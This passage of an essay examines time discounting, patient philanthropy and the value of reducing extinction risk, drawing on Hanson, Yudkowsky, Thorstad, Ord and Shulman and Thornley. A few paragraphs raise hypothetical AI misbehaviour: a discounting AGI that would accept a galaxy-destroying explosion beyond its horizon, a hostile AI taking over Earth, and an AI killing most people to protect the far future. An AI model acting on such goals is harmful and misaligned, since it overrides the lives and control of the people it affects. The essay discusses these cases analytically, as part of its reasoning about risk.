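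Other readers doubted that saving creates anything real. A commenter on *Continuous improvement*, which repeats the googol sum, objected that the sum produces a googol "economic units" while the wealth behind them stays roughly the same. Under *How Best Help Distant Future?*, another of Hanson's posts, a commenter asked what a German could have achieved near the end of the Second World War by handing savings to a government that had already put everyone to work on the war. Hanson replied that economists use "savings" to mean real resources. He is right in general, since someone who skips a holiday and lends the money to a builder frees labour for a house that will still stand decades later. Buying shares is less clear-cut, because the seller may spend the proceeds on a holiday. The commenter who gave the wartime example later said it was no longer a worry for climate change, where the likely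 constraint is how much tax people will accept.

### Whether people care

Hanson's post combines a psychological claim, that people don't care about the distant future, with a moral claim, that they have no duty to care. It also supports the claim that anyone who values future welfare as much as present welfare should be saving for it, which doesn't follow from either of the other two.

The psychological claim rests on revealed preference, the method of inferring what people value from what they choose rather than what they say. The commenter who took the 5 percent rate from the market had used the same method, asking how it could be absurd to treat clean water the way consumers treat their own money. But borrowing to buy a sofa doesn't show what someone thinks about which of two poor families should get clean water first.

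Hanson's version is better, because giving money to distant strangers at least concerns other people, but it still proves less than he suggests. Turning down a return of a googol to one implies giving the recipients a weight below 10^−100, but this doesn't require complete indifference to future people. A pure discount rate of about 1.9 percent a year produces that weight after 12,000 years. Someone who discounts at that rate still gives people a century from now about 15 percent of full weight, so it would be odd to accuse them of not caring about their grandchildren.

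People may also never have thought of it. One commenter in the 2013 thread complained that Hanson assumes everyone knows an argument that is mostly his own, and then explains why they don't act on it. The post's author had promised to set aside money and time for people 12,000 years from now unless someone produced a good objection, and conceded after reading Gwern on institutional mortality. The author seems to have cared about those people but lost confidence in the method.

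In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, Hanson tries to isolate how much people care about those who would benefit. People discover a hole in space that leads to another Earth, and anything they throw in comes out multiplied a million times. He asks how small the multiplier would have to be before readers stopped throwing things in. In one variation, the hole works only one time in a thousand but then delivers a thousand times as much. In another, people can't see through it. Hanson compares the hole to compound interest and wonders why nobody copied Franklin.

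But the people on the other Earth are alive now, so the parable doesn't test pure discounting. A reader who would happily throw food through the hole but wouldn't endow a trust might be discounting later welfare, or might just think the food is more likely than the trust's money to reach the people who need it.

*How Best Help Distant Future?* compares saving with lobbying. The journalist Charles Mann had suggested that people do care about future generations but find the task of helping them bewildering. Hanson doubted this, arguing that saving is simpler than campaigning against global warming because resources will be useful whatever problems the future has. Savers have to trust distant trustees, much as campaigners have to trust governments. Prevention may be cheaper than repair, but with investments growing about 5 percent a year, saving should do more good if the delay is long enough.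 Since people show far more interest in lobbying, Hanson concluded that they "just don't care that much" and that concern about warming is a smokescreen, perhaps an unconscious one, for other policy aims.

The advantage Hanson describes builds slowly, but many campaigners want to protect people who will be alive within decades, including their own children. Mann had also noted that many people don't save for retirement or write a will. If failing to save shows indifference, these people must be indifferent to their own old age. The more natural explanation is that people are bad at this sort of planning. Hanson's evidence better supports the view that people care little about the distant future than the view that they don't care at all.

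Another explanation for weak concern about later generations is that people favour those who feel socially close, as Greene (2024) argues in *Social bias, not time bias*. People want their own pleasures soon, but in experiments this impatience shrinks or disappears when they choose for somebody else. Even when they choose for themselves, they seem to mind the waiting more than the later date. Someone may prefer one biscuit now to two in ten hours, but the delay hardly matters if they will be unconscious for those hours. Cleopatra might put her dessert before a stranger's life, but she would hardly care whether the stranger lived in 1522 or 2022.

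Researchers measure this social discounting by asking people to imagine a ranking of the hundred people closest to them, and then to choose between, for example, $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given rank. On Greene's reading, someone may give nothing to the people of the year 14000 because those people are socially distant, not because of the date, and may give nothing to a stranger across town for the same reason.

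Greene's account fits everyday behaviour better than a steady yearly discount does, but it can't explain why nobody takes Hanson's bargain. If all distant strangers are about equally distant, concern for them levels off instead of shrinking every century. Somebody who gave them even a billionth of full weight should still accept a return of 10^51. People who decline must therefore either give strangers no weight or not believe in the return. The history of waqfs makes the second explanation plausible.

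### Whether anyone should save

The moral claim doesn't follow from any of this. Hanson asks how it can be moral to care about future people almost equally if nobody cares about them at all. But indifference to slaves was once widespread, and that didn't excuse it. His stronger argument is that someone who represents a group, and isn't spending their own wealth, shouldn't assume that the group cares much about future people. Greene describes a long-running argument among economists and philosophers over whether policy should follow people's actual preferences. Those who say it should think that overriding them is authoritarian. Robert Goodin replied that policy has no more reason to copy people's impatience than their trouble with large numbers. Even if Hanson is right about representatives, his argument applies only to public money, and Yudkowsky was asking what matters regardless of who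 pays.

A duty could also be weaker than a zero discounter supposes and still exist. Under the kinship argument in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, people may give later generations less weight than their own. But even if someone born a thousand years from now counted for only 1/500 as much as a person today, an expected return of 17,000 to one would still favour saving.

Hanson's argument is strongest as advice to people who don't discount future welfare. Trammell reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a 12,000-year investment. In his model, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. A small donor gains most by waiting, because impatient funders are already spending on the present.

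Bouchard objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) that recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people today and they put it into an index fund at 7 percent a year, they and their heirs would have about $8.7 trillion by 2126. If they would rather spend it, a donor who holds the money back is overruling them. Trammell accepts this, and thinks donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients would like. This answer is awkward for anyone who shares Hanson's dislike of paternalism.

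Charitable spending can compound too. A child whom a malaria charity saves today may grow up to enlarge the economy, and that gain can lead to further growth. One commenter argued that such opportunities should yield higher returns than shares, because investors have already taken the best opportunities in the stock market, while few people look for projects whose benefits go to others. Savings also cannot make up for extinction. A zero discounter should therefore save only if the loss rate is low, returns grow faster than the value of money falls as people get richer, and nothing else does more good.

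### Deals across time

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Hanson accepted that people living at different times want to divide resources differently, and proposed that they bargain. People now could invest for the future, and future people could agree to remember and revere them. Unlike an appeal to duty, this gives selfish investors a reason to save. The bargain is hard to enforce, because the investors will be dead and their heirs will already have the money when it is time to honour them. Each generation might honour the last in the hope that the next will do the same, but if one generation doesn't, earlier investors can do nothing about it.

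Carl Shulman replied with an example of an agent that doesn't need to bargain because it can rewrite itself. At any moment, it gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to those between one and 100 years away, and none to anything later. These periods are measured from the present, so they move forward as time passes. To prevent this, the agent rewrites its preferences in 2008 so that the periods are always measured from that year.

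Suppose in 2107 the agent can gain one unit of welfare that year at the cost of 1,000 units in 2109. The unaltered agent would refuse, because the loss is two years away and counts as 500 units. The rewritten agent would accept, because 2109 is 101 years after 2008 and welfare in that year counts for nothing. The later selves who would have bargained on behalf of 2109 no longer exist. Hanson agreed that agents who care little about the future can do it great damage if they have the power.

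## The case of human extinction

The largest number in Yudkowsky's post comes from the case of a civilisation spreading from Earth across the Milky Way. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so filling it might take a little over 100,000 years. At a pure discount rate of 5 percent, welfare that far in the future has about 10^−2,227 of its present weight. Yudkowsky asked whether such a civilisation should count for so little next to our own planet. Even if each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a happy person living at that time, together they would matter less than 10^−2,140 times as much as one person today.

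The LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future* does the same calculation for settlers who start at once. They spread from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light, welfare grows with the number of stars they hold, and the weight given to welfare halves every ten years. On these assumptions, the first ten years make up 3.3 percent of the total value and the later years 96.7 percent. The post reverses these figures because it mislabels part of the integral. Even with the correct figures, about 97 percent of the value falls within the first century, and everything after the first thousand years adds two parts in 10^27. The number of stars grows roughly with the square of time, and exponential discounting eventually outweighs any growth of that kind.

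Yudkowsky's other case is about the design of an artificial general intelligence, a machine that could reason about as many subjects as people can. He had met people who wanted to build one, couldn't make their mathematics work over an infinite future, and proposed that the machine stop planning after a thousand years. Such a machine would accept an action that blew up the galaxy at least 1,001 years later. A machine with a 5 percent discount rate would be only slightly safer. It would sacrifice 10^20 people living in year 1,001, and an equal number in every year after that, to give one person six more weeks of life today.

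If the machine always looks a thousand years ahead, the explosion comes within its horizon a year after the machine sets it in motion, and the machine will then have a reason to stop it if it still can. If the cut-off is a fixed date, the machine never has a reason to intervene.

One commenter thought a limited horizon would work better than Yudkowsky claimed, because humans wouldn't want to live in a galaxy that was going to explode in a year. A machine that tried to give them the world they wanted, but gave no weight to anything that happened after year 1,000, would therefore still prevent an explosion in year 1,001. This argument only covers disasters that people in year 1,000 would mind. If the explosion were due in year 13,000, and people in year 1,000 cared as little about the distant future as Hanson thinks people do now, the machine would have almost no reason to prevent it.

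Another commenter had proposed a bounded utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and a bounded one never goes beyond a fixed limit, however many lives are at stake. Yudkowsky called this "a grave sin" if the builder's own values have no limit. But a bounded function need not discount welfare by date. Suppose a future with W life-years scores W / (W + 10^15), and 8 billion people are alive every year. A future that ends after 1,001 years scores about 0.008, and one that lasts a million years scores about 0.89. A machine with this function would work hard to prevent the explosion, but it would put little effort into making the future last two billion years instead of one billion.

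Readers disagreed about whether human values have a limit. One argued that a head of limited size can't contain unlimited desires. In a later thread, others answered that a finite brain can hold a simple rule, such as "fewer deaths are better", and apply it to any number of deaths. Bounded functions also lead to some ugly gambles. If n is large enough, a gamble with a 99.999 percent chance of 2n deaths and a 0.001 percent chance of none ranks above n certain deaths under a bounded function.

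### What a small cut in risk is worth

Decisions about extinction usually involve small changes in its probability. Suppose 8 billion people live in every future year, all about as well off as people today, and a government measure would remove a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies this year. For a planner who uses a pure discount rate of 5 percent, the yearly weights of 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on add up to 1/0.05, or 20. The whole future is then worth 20 years of present welfare, or 160 billion life-years, and the measure is worth 160,000 life-years. A planner who does not discount and expects humanity to last a million years values the future at 8 × 10^15 life-years and the measure at 8 billion. If a health programme could buy a year of life for $100, the first planner should pay up to $16 million for the measure and the second up to $800 billion.

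The 5 percent planner's figure is low even for someone who cares only about people alive today. If those people have 40 years left on average, a one-in-a-million chance of losing those years is an expected loss of 320,000 life-years before discounting. The 5 percent planner would give up only half that to protect everybody who will ever live. A short delay before the disaster changes little, since at 5 percent a catastrophe three years away keeps 86 percent of its weight.

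Lower discount rates also greatly reduce the weight given to the far future. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), Ord gives the example of damage that begins in 500 years and lasts for a billion years. At a rate of 1 percent, the total counts as less bad than one year of the same damage today.

### Extinction as a reason to discount

The million-year figure depends on nothing else wiping out humanity in the meantime. If the yearly probability of extinction is h and the planner's pure discount rate is d, the future is worth about 1/(d + h) years of present welfare.

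| Pure discount rate, d | Yearly extinction risk, h | Value of the future, in years | Life-years from a one-in-a-million cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0 | 20 | 160,000 |
| 5 percent | 0.1 percent | 19.6 | 157,000 |
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 91 | 730,000 |
| 0 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 8 million |
| 0 | 0.01 percent | 10,000 | 80 million |
| 0 | 0.0001 percent | 1 million | 8 billion |

Toby Ord has estimated a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. If any such catastrophe meant extinction, and the risk never fell, h would be about 0.18 percent and a zero discounter's future would be worth about 550 years. The zero discounter would then value the government's measure about 28 times as highly as the 5 percent planner would, compared with 50,000 times in the first version of the example. Much of the planners' practical disagreement therefore depends on how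 long they expect humanity to last.

Discounting for extinction is instrumental because it reflects only the chance that nobody will be alive. People can reduce this discount by lowering the risk. If they permanently halve an annual extinction risk of 0.1 percent, the discounted expected length of the future doubles from 1,000 years to 2,000 for someone who applies no other discount, but grows only from 19.6 years to 19.8 for someone who also discounts future welfare at 5 percent a year.

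Hanson's investment is worthless if no one survives to receive it, even if it returns a googol to one. Someone who saves for the year 14000 should therefore also want to prevent extinction, since every increase in the chance of survival raises the fund's expected value. The fund might pay for prevention later. At 2 percent a year, it would be about 52 times larger after two centuries. Waiting could be the better plan if the main danger were that far away, but money spent in year 200 can't prevent a war in year 30.

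### If the danger continues

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing the risk of extinction is often no more valuable when the risk is higher. He starts with a model where every century has the same value and the same chance of extinction. Halving this century's risk then gains half a century's worth of welfare on average, whatever the risk was. If the risk is 20 percent, halving it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and if it is 2 percent, halving it adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth fifty.

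The result gets worse for the pessimist if later centuries are more valuable. Suppose the value of each century grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20 percent per century, and about 75 million times as much if it is 0.2 percent. Protecting the galactic civilisation in Yudkowsky's example is therefore valuable mainly if that civilisation has a good chance of lasting.

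Prevention can still have enormous value if the danger is high now but soon passes. With a 20 percent risk in each of the next two centuries and 0.01 percent a century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. *High risk, low reward* gives this figure for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but the formula yields 16 centuries in that case. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the danger passes.

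Thorstad doubts that safety is so close. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000, a tiny part of his estimate of the total risk. A hostile AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars as well. New safety technology can also create dangers. Ord and others are wary even of asteroid deflection, the project of Hanson's billionaire, because the same technology could be used to push an asteroid towards Earth.

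These are good reasons for doubt, although Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Even an unlikely prospect of safety can also matter. A planner who gives the two-century scenario a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expects a 20 percent risk every century forever, would value the measure at about 16 centuries. That value falls below one century only if the planner gives the two-century scenario less than about a 0.6 percent chance.

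Thorstad points out that people who want to give the far future less weight could appeal to extinction risk instead of pure time preference. They could agree with Yudkowsky that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs and still spend most of their money on the present.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, examine how extinction risk affects people's own patience. In their model, selfish people discount the future because they may die before they can enjoy it, and it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves don't need to discount for their own deaths, because births replace the dead, but they still discount for extinction, which would end the whole family. Suppose the yearly chance of an individual death is 1 percent, and people raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1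 percent a year to 1 percent. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.1 percent to 2 percent. For someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a family of constant size, the rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

The economists conclude that greater danger makes people less willing to invest in preventing it. That follows for projects that pay off slowly and for cuts in risk of a fixed size, but not for all prevention. In the same example, after the risk estimate rises, halving this year's extinction risk is worth more than five times as much to the selfish person, even allowing for the extra impatience. To the family, it is worth half a year's welfare both before and after the rise, which is Thorstad's result with years in place of centuries.

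Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. This is a large exception, since few people would pay for prevention they expected to fail. The effect may also be too small to notice. The economists cite a review of experiments in which people discounted their own future by about 33 percent a year on average, and an extra percentage point would hardly change their behaviour.

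### What citizens would pay for

Hanson argued that representatives shouldn't assume that citizens care much about future people. If he was right, a government should spend on preventing extinction only what its citizens would pay to protect themselves and the future people they do care about. Someone who doesn't discount future welfare might expect that budget to be very small.

Carl Shulman, whose argument about time travel prompted Yudkowsky's post, later worked out such a budget with the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Their paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applies the US government's ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17 percent over the next century and about 1.85 percent over the next decade. They propose spending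 less than $400 billion over ten years on measures such as vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and work on AI safety.

The two philosophers assume that these measures would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then discount it at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all of it came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even if nobody cares about later generations. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over five times the costs. With $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate as well, the ratio is over 20.

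Discounting reduces the benefits only slightly here because they arrive so soon. The assumption about how well the measures work matters much more. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, but this restates the assumption. On their most cautious figures, the measures break even if they lower the estimated risk by about 0.06 points, or a thirtieth. If the true risk were a tenth of Ord's estimate, the measures would have to remove a third of it to break even. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can draw on experience. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost.

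A government that valued every one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk at 8 billion life-years would go much further. Shulman and Thornley expect that it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and that voters would soon throw it out. *Rationalists don't care about the future* gives the more alarming example of an AI so concerned with the distant future that it kills 90 percent of people because they pose a threat during a dangerous transition.

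Shulman and Thornley argue that the ordinary policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme one, partly because each additional measure achieves less. If an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, once it spreads, a 10 percent chance of permanently ending civilisation, the overall risk is 1 percent. A measure that halves the chance of spread cuts that risk by 0.5 percentage points, and a second measure that halves the other chance cuts it by only 0.25 points. But with a million-year future, the remaining 0.25 percent risk is still an expected loss of 20 trillion life-years, so a zero discounter would not accept the ordinary policy as close enough. The argument based on what voters will accept is more persuasive.

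Citizens can also pay for protection that mainly benefits later generations. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation. This is consistent with Hanson's principle, although Shulman and Thornley think people's concern can grow. They cite a survey in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that humanity barely survives. The figure rose to 50 percent when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Hanson could fairly answer that giving an opinion in a survey costs nothing. Asking the same people for the $5 would be a better test.

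### Comparisons that hold at any rate

Planners can sometimes agree about a risk of extinction without agreeing on a discount rate. Ord noticed that the pure discount rate had dropped out of a calculation by the economist Charles Jones about the benefits and dangers of AI, and worked out how general the result was. Let V be the value of the whole future at whatever rate the planner prefers. A new technology would multiply everyone's welfare by k at every future date, but humanity has only a probability s of surviving its development. Leaving the technology alone is worth V, and developing it is worth s × k × V. The two are equal when

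s = 1/k

and V has cancelled out. If the technology would make life 25 percent better, k is 1.25, and the planner should accept any risk of extinction below 20 percent. The planner who values the future at 20 years and the one who values it at a million reach the same answer. Future population and later extinction risks cancel too, provided that the technology doesn't affect them.

Under this rule, a technology that would make life ten times better would be worth a 90 percent chance of extinction. Ord finds this "a little disconcerting", but replies that people shouldn't take such a risk if they can get the same benefits more safely by developing the technology slowly.

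The discount rate matters again once delay is an option. Suppose the technology would make life 25 percent better but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A planner who discounts at 5 percent a year should wait a year if doing so lowers that chance by about half a percentage point. If the planner does not discount and expects a million-year future, a reduction of one in ten million is enough.
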